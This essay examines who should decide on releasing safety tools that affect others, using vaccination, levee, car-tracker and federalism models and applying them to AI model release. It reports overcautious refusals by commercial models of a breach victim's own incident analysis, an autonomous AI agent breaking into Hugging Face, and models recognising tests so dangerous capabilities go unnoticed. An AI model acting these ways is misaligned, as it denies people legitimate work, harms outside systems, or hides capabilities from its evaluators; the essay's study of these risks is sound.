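# Who should decide on releasing safety tools that affect other people

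## What is a safety tool that affects others, and who could decide about it?

Many of the tools people use to protect themselves also change the risks to others. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect a classmate, and a town that raises its riverbank may send floodwater to the town opposite. Economists and public health experts have long asked whether the users of such tools or some higher authority should decide about them. Developers and governments now face the same question about AI models.

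In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox web browser for security flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 22. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. It then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users, most of whom presumably did not know about the search.

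Anthropic also asked the model to write exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a flaw, for the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits, and both worked only in a test setup without some of the browser's normal defences. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, but that this was unlikely to last very long. It lasted about a month. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer model had produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

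Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports Google's finding that criminal groups had probably also used AI to discover and exploit a flaw in a popular open-source system that would have let them get past two-factor authentication. Google inferred that AI was used from the style of the code, which had too many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating, so the evidence is circumstantial.

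Who should decide whether a company may supply a model like this, and to whom? The company knows the model best, but it does not run the hospitals and banks that its customers might defend or attack, and the people who depend on them have no say in the company's decision. A government can claim to represent those people, but it has less direct knowledge of the model and the software.

### Effects on people who did not choose

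A safety tool is a product, procedure or system meant to protect its user or someone else from harm. Its use can also have effects on other people that economists call externalities. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) introduces these as effects on people not directly involved in a transaction. More exactly, an externality is a benefit or harm to people who took no part in the decision, where the decider does not get paid for the benefit or pay for the harm. Benefits of this kind are called positive externalities, and harms are called negative externalities.

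The textbook definition in CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* requires instead that the decision-maker take no account of the effect. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but they differ when, say, someone gets a flu shot mainly to protect a frail parent. She has taken the parent into account, but nobody pays her for it.

How much of an effect is external depends on who decides. Marginal Revolution University's *Externalities and Incentives* mentions firms that offer their workers free flu shots. A worker who decides alone gains nothing from not infecting her colleagues. Her employer does gain, because fewer staff fall ill, so part of the benefit that is external when she decides is a private gain when the employer decides. Similarly, if one authority is responsible for both banks of a river, a flood on the far bank is not external to its decision.

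Safety tools affect outsiders in different ways. A vaccine that stops transmission has mostly positive effects on them, because the people who take it no longer pass on the infection. A vaccine that only prevents symptoms does much less for anyone else. A levee, a bank that keeps a river off the land behind it, can have mostly negative effects on outsiders, because it often sends the water to the other side of the river. A program that finds software flaws has both effects. It makes software safer where maintainers repair what it finds, but more dangerous where attackers exploit the flaws first. Smallpox inoculation was also mixed, because it protected the patient but could infect the neighbours. A tool's effects also depend on its setting, so a levee across from an empty marsh may harm nobody.

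The flaw-finding program is also dual-use, meaning that people can use it both to protect and to attack. This is narrower than having mixed effects. A levee can flood the far bank even if nobody means any harm and the town behind it behaves well. Much of the harm from a dual-use tool occurs because someone else chooses to attack with it, so whoever decides on its release can at least try to withhold it from likely attackers while letting others use it.

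These tools are hard to sort. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described AI as dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and gave software that looks for vulnerabilities as an example of dual-use technology. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same assistance can support benign use and misuse. It rejects refusing requests by topic as too simple and proposes that developers judge each request along several dimensions.

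In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) adds that a user can modify a model built only for beneficial purposes until it serves harmful ones. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by publishing only some of the technical information, because a user will know either too little to operate the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, the makers of a Microsoft chatbot worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot, while the rest had one that produced nothing.

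### Decisions and deciders

A decision right is the recognised power to say whether people may use or supply a tool, on what terms, and whether they must use it. Whoever holds that power has roughly five options:

- Require the tool. Laws that make polio vaccination a condition for schoolchildren are an example from Marginal Revolution University. Where refusal brings a penalty or exclusion, the measure is compulsory.
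- Subsidise it, as governments do when they hold down the price of vaccines.
- Permit it, which includes making no rule at all.
- Restrict it to some users or uses. Shevlane describes laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen the orders, because a customer could in theory want the material for a weapon.
- Forbid it, as several US cities have done with facial recognition by the police.

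The options combine. A government can require a vaccine for nurses, subsidise it for pensioners and leave everyone else alone.

An individual user, a town, a state in a federation, a national government or an international body could decide about a safety tool. An individual can normally bind only herself, and international bodies mostly depend on governments to carry out their decisions. The tool's developer is harder to place among these because it has no public authority, yet by declining to supply the tool it can decide for every possible user, at least until a competitor offers the same thing.

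A local actor is a person, firm, town or developer that decides for itself and knows its own circumstances better than outsiders do. A central authority is a body whose decision binds many local actors. These terms are relative, so the same organization can be either one. Anthropic is a local actor compared with the US government, because it is one of several firms and knows its own model in detail. It looks much more like a central authority to a hospital that wants to check its software, since Anthropic sets one policy for all its customers and knows little about any particular one.

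In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards treated as offensive material. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines. Safeguards that make sense for strangers had kept a victim from using the commercial models to investigate its own break-in. This is a single case, and Commey points out that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

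Governments, too, have authority over some organizations but not others. US controls on chip exports bind American companies and may slow the training of future models in China, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

Decisions about an AI model are also split among several parties. In Commey's breakdown, the laboratory chooses the form of release, cloud providers control identity checks and usage limits, and the business that adopts the model chooses where to run it. Security groups and open-source maintainers influence how many defenders get early access and for how long, and a regulator can impose reporting duties or liability. People arguing about whether AI should be "open" tend to treat all of these as one decision.

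### How developers release AI models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. A coarser division into four forms is enough for the question of who decides.

When a model is for internal use only, only the developer's own staff can run it, but it can still harm outsiders. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been running in cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that regulators look at the terms of public release but don't look closely enough at how a model will be deployed, which is where the July failure occurred.

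Trusted access means that the developer gives the model only to approved users, usually defenders of important systems. It can be permanent or a head start before wider release. A head start helps only if the defenders find flaws and write, test and install the repairs before it ends.

Under general hosted access, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Users don't get the information they would need to copy it. The developer can watch for abuse, shut out an offender or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, though at first the company limited access to users it had approved.

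The fourth form is open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, adapt it to local needs and remove its safeguards. Some models need a lot of hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. It recommended at least 64 specialised AI chips to run the model, so a small hospital could download it but would struggle to run it.

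The developer can end internal use at any time, and it can also end trusted or general access if it has kept the weights on servers it controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted service because the developer can then update or shut down every running copy if a problem appears. The developer can still release the weights openly later, but it cannot reverse that release, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on.

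However, withdrawing access does not undo what users have already done with the model. An attacker who used it to find a software flaw can still exploit that flaw until someone repairs it. Hosting also does not fully protect the model, because a well-equipped adversary may steal the weights or train an imitation on the model's answers.

### What the answer depends on

The first thing to consider is how much the tool affects other people, because if the effect is close to nothing, there is little reason to overrule the user. The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the tool. If an attacker can get an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one does little to protect the attacker's victims, and it may leave defenders without help they could not have found themselves.

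Local needs also vary, and the more they vary, the worse a single rule will fit. Mozilla has a full-time security team and reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with AI. It thinks defenders can now win decisively. A library that two volunteers maintain in the evenings may get just as many reports and have no way to deal with them.

Each possible decider knows different things. The developer has tested the model, the defender knows which of its old machines will break after an update, and a government may know of attackers that neither has heard of. Even the developer's knowledge is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

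Reversibility matters more when knowledge is poor, because a decider who can undo a decision can try something and watch the results. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Open weights make this dilemma worse in one respect, since a single developer's mistake affects people beyond that developer's customers.

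Finally, the decider's motives matter. Anthropic's account of its work on Firefox is useful evidence, and Mozilla confirms the 22 repairs, but the same post promotes a security product that Anthropic was bringing to its customers. Commey argues that commercial interest can lead a laboratory to restrict or release more than is good for the public. Restricted access protects subscription income, while open release can win users and undercut a rival's product even as misuse harms strangers. Shevlane replies to the worry about corporate power that a firm can host a model without controlling access to it, because outside bodies could make those decisions or governments could regulate them. But public deciders have their own interests too, and Commey counts political capture among the possible losses from controlled access.

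## When do people left to themselves adopt too little protection, or too much?

A person who decides only for herself adopts a safety tool when her own benefit, b, exceeds her cost, c. Society gains from her adoption when b + e > c, where e is the effect on everyone else. This effect is negative if the tool harms other people.

Suppose a vaccine costs a woman 10 in money, time and discomfort. It is worth 6 to her and 8 to the people she would otherwise infect. She declines it, and society misses a net gain of 4. Now suppose a town can raise its levee for 10. The levee would save the town 12 in flood damage but cause 5 in damage across the river. The town builds it, and the two sides of the river together are 3 worse off.

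An external effect doesn't always lead people to adopt too little or too much protection. If the vaccine is worth 12 to the woman, she takes it for her own sake, and other people still get their benefit of 8. Economists call such an externality inframarginal, because counting it would not change her choice. Albrecht and Rajagopalan apply this idea to COVID-19 vaccines in *Inframarginal Externalities*. They cite American data for one week of December 2021, when unvaccinated people were twice as likely as vaccinated people to catch the disease but twenty times as likely to die of it. Most of the benefit therefore went to the person vaccinated. Albrecht and Rajagopalan conclude that people who still refused may have been acting on beliefs about the vaccine or the government, rather than relying on other people's immunity. This argument is more convincing for old people than for healthy young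 adults, who had much less to gain themselves.

### The vaccination game

In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) calculated what share of families would vaccinate out of self-interest when each family's best choice depends on what other families do. Their model uses R₀, the number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible, and r, the risk parents see in the vaccine divided by the risk they see in catching the disease.

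If R₀ is 5 and 80% of people are immune, four of the five people each case would otherwise infect are safe, so each case leads to only one more. Any higher coverage makes the disease die out. In general, elimination requires coverage above 1 − 1/R₀.

Parents in the model vaccinate if an unvaccinated child's chance of infection is greater than r, whether or not that eliminates the disease. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review, gives that chance at coverage x as 1 − 1/((1 − x)R₀). The formula holds because each case infects on average one other person while a disease persists at a steady level, which requires the share of the population still susceptible to be 1/R₀, or 20% here. At 60% coverage, 40% of people are unvaccinated and half of them are still susceptible, so an unvaccinated child has a one-in-two chance of eventually catching the disease.

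If r is 0.5, meaning that parents think the vaccine half as dangerous as the disease, then at 60% coverage the two risks are equal and nobody has a reason to change. Setting the chance of infection equal to r and solving for x gives the general result:

self-interested coverage = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r))

Voluntary coverage stops at 60%, although elimination needs 80%. The 60% level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

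The same figures show how large the externality is. At 60% coverage, 20% of each generation catches the disease, and at 80% nobody does, so vaccinating another 20% of children prevents one infection per vaccination. Without the vaccine, each of those children would have had a one-in-two chance of infection, so half of the benefit goes to other people. Their parents weigh a vaccine risk of 0.5 against a benefit of 0.5, while society gets a benefit of 1 for the same risk.

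An r of 0.5 is high, and the gap shrinks quickly as parents come to trust the vaccine. Ku, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudinal analysis of vaccination effects to lead endemic phases*, calculated that at an r of 0.1, self-interested coverage is 78% for a disease that needs 80% coverage to be eliminated, and 89% for a more infectious disease that needs 90%. But in the model, coverage stays below the threshold as long as parents see any risk in the vaccine, so some infection remains.

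The equilibrium is also fragile. Bauch and Earn found that a vaccine scare tends to reduce uptake more for diseases that spread more easily, such as measles and whooping cough, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the fear has mostly passed. "Voluntary policies are victims of their own success," Bauch said in the Centre of Excellence for Early Childhood Development's *The Vaccination Game* (2005). As coverage recovers, infection gets rarer, and each family that hasn't vaccinated has less to gain from doing so.

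Help after an outbreak can further weaken the incentive to get protected in advance. *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox* (Molina and Earn, 2015) models a vaccine that kills about one recipient in a million, a disease that kills about 30% of the people it infects, and a 1% chance of an outbreak in a lifetime. People could vaccinate in advance or wait and see. A stronger emergency response made waiting safer, so fewer people vaccinated in advance, and up to a certain level of effort expected deaths did not fall. As long as some people choose each option, waiting must carry the same risk as the vaccine, and the emergency response does not change the vaccine's risk.

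The best coverage for society can depend on how many people are already vaccinated. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) considers a vaccine that is worse for its user than the infection, but less than twice as bad. Starting a programme with such a vaccine may be a mistake. But if a misguided mandate has already brought coverage close to the elimination threshold, vaccinating enough people to reach it reduces the total burden of vaccination and infection, because each of the last vaccinations prevents more than one infection.

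### Do parents behave like this?

The model assumes that parents know the risks, care only about their own child and meet everyone else at random. Each assumption affects the size of the shortfall.

People don't mix at random. *A simulation analysis to characterize the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) describes earlier work in which the structure of people's contacts changed their incentives enough for voluntary vaccination to eradicate a disease, which the random-mixing model had ruled out. Imitation may also help. The title of *Open-minded imitation* indicates that people who copy each other in the right way can come close to the best coverage for society.

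Many parents also care about strangers. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* uses a telephone survey of 1,015 parents about a 2013 polio campaign. Of the models the researchers tried, the best fit was one in which some parents understood that the campaign would protect other people and gave weight to that.

Albrecht and Rajagopalan cite a study of vaccination against human papillomavirus in Dallas, Texas, which found that people were more likely to complete the course where their neighbours had completed it. If free-riding were the main influence, they would have been less likely to. Neighbours share clinics, schools and opinions, however, so these similarities could hide some free-riding. Albrecht and Rajagopalan also mention church members who objected to vaccination but became more willing after a local measles outbreak, as the vaccination game predicts. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through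 a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review, finds support for free-riding motives alongside the effects of trust, social norms and misinformation. The game seems good at predicting whether people will vaccinate too little or too much, but poor at predicting coverage in a particular town.

### When one person's protection makes another's worth more

In the vaccination game, my neighbour's protection makes mine less valuable, but in other cases it can make mine more valuable. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) analysed one such case in *Interdependent Security*, where airlines can pay to screen their own passengers' luggage but still receive unscreened bags from other airlines. They had in mind the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in which the bomb travelled in a bag transferred from another flight.

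In an example with invented numbers, two airlines each decide whether to screen their own passengers' bags. A bomb would cost an airline 1,000, and a second bomb would add nothing because the plane would already be lost. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb from its own passengers. If its partner doesn't screen, it also has a 10% chance of a bomb in a transferred bag, whether or not it screens. When the partner screens, the airline saves an average of 200 (20% of 1,000) by screening. When the partner doesn't, it saves only 180, because one time in ten a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway.

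When screening costs 190, each airline screens only if it expects the other to. Two outcomes are stable: both screen, at a cost of 190 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. The airlines can therefore be stuck with too little protection even though neither wants to free-ride. Kunreuther and Heal point out that in a larger group, getting a few members to invest may lead all the others to invest. A temporary push could then be enough, whereas in the vaccination game families would have a reason to stop vaccinating once the push ended.

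### Hidden and visible car trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on and follow the signal. Nothing on the car warns a thief, so the device doesn't make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the one parked next to it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how Lojack affects people who don't have it. According to the lecture slides *Lojack*, they used data on 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994, including local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. The company needed each police force's cooperation, so it entered one market at a time, which let the researchers compare cities with and without the device.

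*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of its working paper, reports that where Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so these falls don't measure Lojack's effect. The more useful estimate is that every three devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

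Only about 2% of cars carried a Lojack device five years after the company entered a market, but even so few can matter, because a single transmitter is enough to lead the police to a workshop that takes stolen cars apart for their parts. In the slides' example, 3% of cars have a transmitter, so a workshop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one of them. With 100 cars, the chance is 95%.

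The owner, or the owner's insurer, received less than 10% of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more device brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. Some insurers offered discounts, but NBER notes that these were far too small to bring about the best level of use. This makes sense, since an insurer that pays for a customer's transmitter mostly prevents thefts from people insured elsewhere or not at all.

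Lojack had a different effect in Mexico. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied an agreement under which Ford fitted Lojack to all new cars of certain models in four states. Ford's dealers advertised this heavily, so thieves knew which models to avoid. Using insurance records from 1999 to 2004, he compared theft rates before and after the programme began, allowing for local trends. He could not simply use the other states as a comparison group, because thieves might have moved there.

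Some thieves evidently moved to states without the programme. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year, while thefts of the same Ford models in states without the programme rose by 52%, or about 22 a year. The rise was concentrated in the nearest states, within about 320 kilometres. The thieves seem to have moved because they wanted parts for particular models.

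Thefts still fell overall, by about 97 a year counting only these two groups. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models. But there were many more of those cars, and his estimate for them in the four states is too imprecise to rule out a rise larger than the whole gain. Even on the favourable count, the reduction in thefts for protected owners was almost a quarter larger than the net reduction for everyone.

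Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that the transmitter greatly benefited other people when thieves could not tell which cars had it, but that this hidden version sold too little, while the advertised version, which thieves could identify, reached more cars but pushed some thefts onto other people. Ford ended the programme in 2006, having gained no market share from it.

### The free-driver problem

A visible car tracker moves harm to other people, but each owner still decides only about her own car. Other measures set a single level of protection for everybody, and if one is cheap, a single actor can choose that level alone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, called this the free-driver problem. His example was solar geoengineering, in which a country would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Cutting emissions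 is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others, but spraying may be cheap enough for one frightened country to do it for the whole world.

Imagine five countries that would like cooling of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 degrees. Each can add cooling at almost no cost, and none can take it away. The first four stop when the total reaches what they want, but the fifth continues until it reaches 3 degrees. If each country's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level, the total loss is smallest at the average, 1.2 degrees, and about four times as high at 3 degrees.

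The fifth country is right about its own interests, and more information would not change its mind. Weitzman therefore proposed a voting rule under which the level rises only if a large enough majority agrees. The required majority depends on how much worse it is to have too much of the measure than too little. The problem also shrinks if other countries can undo the action cheaply, though countries might then spend money working against each other.

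### The unilateralist's curse

People can act too often even when they all want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all care about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. They show that if each acts on her own judgement, the step will be taken more often than it should be.

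Suppose ten laboratories could each release a tool that would do more harm than good. Each assesses it carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases the tool. That chance rises with the number of laboratories able to release it, from 41% with five to 88% with twenty.

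*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the laboratory that releases a safety tool is likely to be the one that most overestimated its value. Schubert's (2022) encyclopedia entry on the unilateralist's curse gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia and leaks of information about weapons.

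The opposite error arises when everyone has to agree. If any of the ten can veto a good release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the release has a 35% chance of going ahead. International bodies that decide by consensus face this problem. Giving many actors the power to block releases is therefore not generally safer than giving them the power to release, because it prevents some harmful releases but also blocks some good ones.

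This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Laboratories read the same papers and may run the same tests, so a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test could mislead them all. The table compares independent errors with a case in which, half the time, all ten laboratories rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict. That shared verdict is wrong one time in ten.

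| Who decides | Harmful release happens, independent errors | Harmful release happens, partly shared errors | Good release happens, independent errors | Good release happens, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten can release | 65% | 38% | almost 100% | 95% |
| One decider | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Six of ten must agree | 0.01% | 5% | 99.8% | 95% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0% | 5% | 35% | 62% |

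Shared errors make the curse milder, because ten laboratories that think alike act more like one laboratory. But shared errors also make voting much less useful. A vote almost removes the danger when errors are independent, but it cannot correct a mistake that everyone has made from the same evidence. Running a different test would probably help more in that case.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people in this position from acting alone, and describe three ways to follow it. The actors can share their evidence and deliberate together. If they can't talk, each can adjust her own estimate to account for her decision only mattering when the others have held back. Or each can defer to the group, for instance by doing what a majority would choose, even if she is still convinced the majority is wrong.

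Learning that other laboratories declined to release a tool can greatly change how confident a laboratory should be in its own judgement. Suppose it starts out thinking a release is as likely to be good as harmful, and its own assessment, which is right nine times out of ten, favours release. It should now be 90% confident that the release is good. If it learns that one equally reliable laboratory independently assessed the same release and declined, its confidence should return to 50%. After a second such refusal, it should be 90% confident that the release is harmful. This reasoning holds only if the others declined because of what they found. They may not have looked yet, or may have had commercial reasons to wait.

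Deferring to others can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. People who acted against the consensus have often been right, and the principle would have stopped many of them.

We can use the figures for independent errors to estimate roughly when each side is likely to be correct. Compared with a single decider, letting any of ten actors release allows the 10% of good releases that the single decider would have blocked, but it also lets through another 55% of the harmful ones. If a harmful release does as much damage as a good one does good, freedom to act gives better results overall as long as fewer than about 15% of proposed releases are harmful. Most inventions and publications may well meet that condition. If a harmful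 release does ten times as much damage, the limit falls below 2%.

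## When does a central decision do better than local ones?

If one authority decides on a release, the most optimistic of ten laboratories can no longer make that decision for everybody. But the authority's decision applies to places with different needs, such as a town on a flood plain and a town on a hill. Economists who study federal states have worked out when the gain from central control outweighs the loss from treating different places alike.

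### The decentralization theorem

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates compared two ways of providing goods that everyone in an area shares: each area having its own level, or the central government setting one level for the whole country. His decentralization theorem holds that local levels leave people at least as well off as any uniform level, and usually better off, if central provision saves no money and no area's choice affects another.

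When each area's choice affects only that area, what is best for each area is also best for the country. A uniform level can do as well only if every area wants the same level.

Lockwood (2005), in *Fiscal Decentralization*, distinguishes three cases. If areas don't affect each other and have the same needs, local and central decisions are equally good. If they don't affect each other but their needs differ, local decisions are better. If they do affect each other and have the same needs, a central decision is better, because the central government counts effects on other areas that each area would ignore. Most disputes about safety tools involve areas that affect each other and have different needs, so the answer depends on how large those effects and differences are.

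The comparison also assumes that each government does what is best for its own residents, that the central government can't vary the level from place to place, and that the areas can't bargain with each other. Lockwood points out that the result holds for private goods as well as shared ones, so it applies to both vaccines and levees.

### An illustration with two towns

Suppose two towns, one beside a marsh and one on a hill, each choose how much to spray against mosquitoes. The numbers are invented. A town that chooses an amount x gets a benefit of v for each unit and pays x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. It also gets s for each unit the other town chooses, because mosquitoes fly:

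town's net gain = v·x − x²/2 + s·(the other town's x)

The marsh town's v is m + d and the hill town's is m − d, so d measures how much their needs differ. If m is 10 and d is 3, the values are 13 and 7.

A town that decides for itself stops at x = v, where one more unit costs as much as the town gains from it. One more unit is worth v + s to the two towns together, so the best level is v + s. The loss from missing the best level is half the square of the gap. Each town falls short by s when it decides alone, so the total loss is s². A central authority that has to set one level for both towns does best with m + s, which is d too low for the marsh town and d too high for the hill town, so the total loss is d².

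| | Marsh and hill levels, s = 2 | Total loss, s = 2 | Marsh and hill levels, s = 5 | Total loss, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 15 and 9 | 0 | 18 and 12 | 0 |
| Each town decides | 13 and 7 | 4 | 13 and 7 | 25 |
| One central level | 12 and 12 | 9 | 15 and 15 | 9 |

Central choice therefore does better when the external effect s is larger than the difference d, whether that effect is a benefit or a harm. If the towns were building levees and each unit did 5 of damage to the other town, they would again choose 13 and 7, but the best levels would be 8 and 2. The losses would still be 25 for local choice and 9 for a central level.

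Even when the central level is better overall, it can leave one town worse off. When s is 5, the central level raises the marsh town's net gain from 119.5 to 157.5 but cuts the hill town's from 89.5 to 67.5. The hill town would have good reason to vote against the central level unless it received compensation.

The towns would do better if they agreed that each would spray 5 units more than it would on its own. They would then reach the best levels, and each would gain 12.5. The theorem therefore has to rule out bargaining. Lockwood finds it plausible that bargaining is often too costly, and gives the example of sulphur dioxide that drifts across state borders. A million computer owners couldn't meet to negotiate as two mayors could. Even two mayors might struggle to keep an agreement, because each town would gain by secretly spraying less than it promised.

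In some models, local governments correct external effects without central help. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe one by Wellisch (1993) in which communities pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and these payments also lead them to provide the right amount of public goods. Agrawal and colleagues regard such results as exceptions.

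A central minimum can also beat both arrangements in the table. Suppose s is 2 and the authority requires at least 9 units but lets towns do more. The marsh town still chooses 13 and the hill town moves up to 9, so the total loss falls to 2. When s is 5, a minimum no longer helps, because the best one is 15 and neither town would choose to go above it. For levees, the equivalent would be a maximum. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a related result for a country whose people care how much of a good their fellow citizens get. For some range of these preferences, a common minimum with local additions was more efficient than any other system the paper analysed.

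The illustration leaves out any savings from doing things centrally. If one authority can buy vaccines more cheaply than fifty states, or hire experts whom fifty states would have to share, those savings count in favour of a central decision, alongside s². In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) apply this reasoning to the United States. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of AI models, which is a national industry with large economies of scale, and weaker for uses such as mortgage decisions, where states have long experience.

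Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, recommends giving a decision to the lowest level of government whose territory contains both its benefits and its costs, so a central decision need not be a national one. For the two towns, that level would be a joint mosquito board. No existing government is large enough to meet this standard for software that runs in every country.

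The simple test can also fail under other assumptions about costs and preferences. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that a larger external effect sometimes narrows the gap between central and local provision. This can happen when areas that choose for themselves spend more than the centre would, because a larger effect means their neighbours gain more from that spending.

### What the authority does not know

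So far the authority has known the right average level. Suppose instead that it misses by an amount that averages zero and has variance σ². Its expected loss rises to d² + σ², and central choice wins only if

s² > d² + σ²

With s at 5 and d at 3, central choice stops being worthwhile once the standard deviation σ exceeds 4. The right average level is 15, so an authority whose typical error is a little over a quarter of that level would do as much harm as it prevented.

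Towns can also misjudge their own needs. If each town's error has variance τ², the loss from local choice rises to s² + τ². The comparison therefore depends on how much worse the authority's judgement is than the towns'. The authority's judgement may even be better, for instance when a government has secret intelligence about attackers.

Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to expect local decisions to do better in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle this week. People can't easily pass this knowledge to a planner, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. For example, an engineer who has walked a levee after every storm knows where it leaks, but much of what she knows will not be in her annual report.

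Hayek's argument also helps with a weak point in Oates's theorem, the assumption that the centre must treat every area alike, which is false if taken literally. Lockwood notes that in many countries public spending per head varies predictably between regions, and nobody expects an inland county to get as much flood defence as a coastal one. But suppose the authority knows that one town has a value of 13 and the other a value of 7, but not which is which. Its best choice is to give both the same level, and it loses d² just as if a law had required uniformity. Oates gives this lack of local information as one reason why central governments rarely fit their policies to each place. His other reason is that people expect equal treatment, which makes it politically hard to provide more in some areas than in others, even when that would be efficient.

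Lockwood found surprisingly few tests of whether local governments make better use of local knowledge. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002) found that US states whose residents disagreed more about the sale of spirits were more likely to let their counties decide. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the counties chose what their residents wanted. Faguet (2004) found better evidence in Bolivia, where investment in education and social services moved closely in line with measures of need after the country decentralised in 1994.

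Lockwood reports conflicting results on vaccination. Khaleghian (2003) found that decentralised countries vaccinated more of their infants, but only among low-income countries. Treisman (2002) considered several measures of decentralisation together and found that the usual one, the share of public spending that local governments control, made no difference to vaccination rates. Both studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, so neither result is strong evidence.

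### Paying instead of ordering

Hayek thought prices were valuable because they let people respond to conditions elsewhere without knowing about them. An authority can use the same idea by paying each town s for every unit of protection. A town then gains v + s from one more unit and chooses v + s. Both towns reach the best level, and the authority never has to learn how much either values protection. Where the external effect is harmful, the authority charges the towns instead.

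The authority has to know s, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the external effect is 5 and the authority pays only 3. Each town is then 2 short of its best level, and the total loss is 4. That is still better than the loss of 25 from leaving the towns alone, or the loss of 9 from ordering a perfectly judged uniform level. Any payment below twice the right amount is better than none.

Oates himself proposed a version of this in 1972. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he recommended matching grants, in which the central government pays a share of what a local government spends, with a larger share where more of the benefit goes elsewhere. In the illustration, the right share would be 28% for the marsh town and 42% for the hill town. To set both exactly, an authority would need to know the towns' values, which it doesn't need to know for a payment per unit.

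One reason to order protection rather than pay for it is the expense. At 5 a unit, the authority pays 150, and 100 of that goes on spraying the towns would have done anyway. It has to raise this money through taxes, which have costs of their own.

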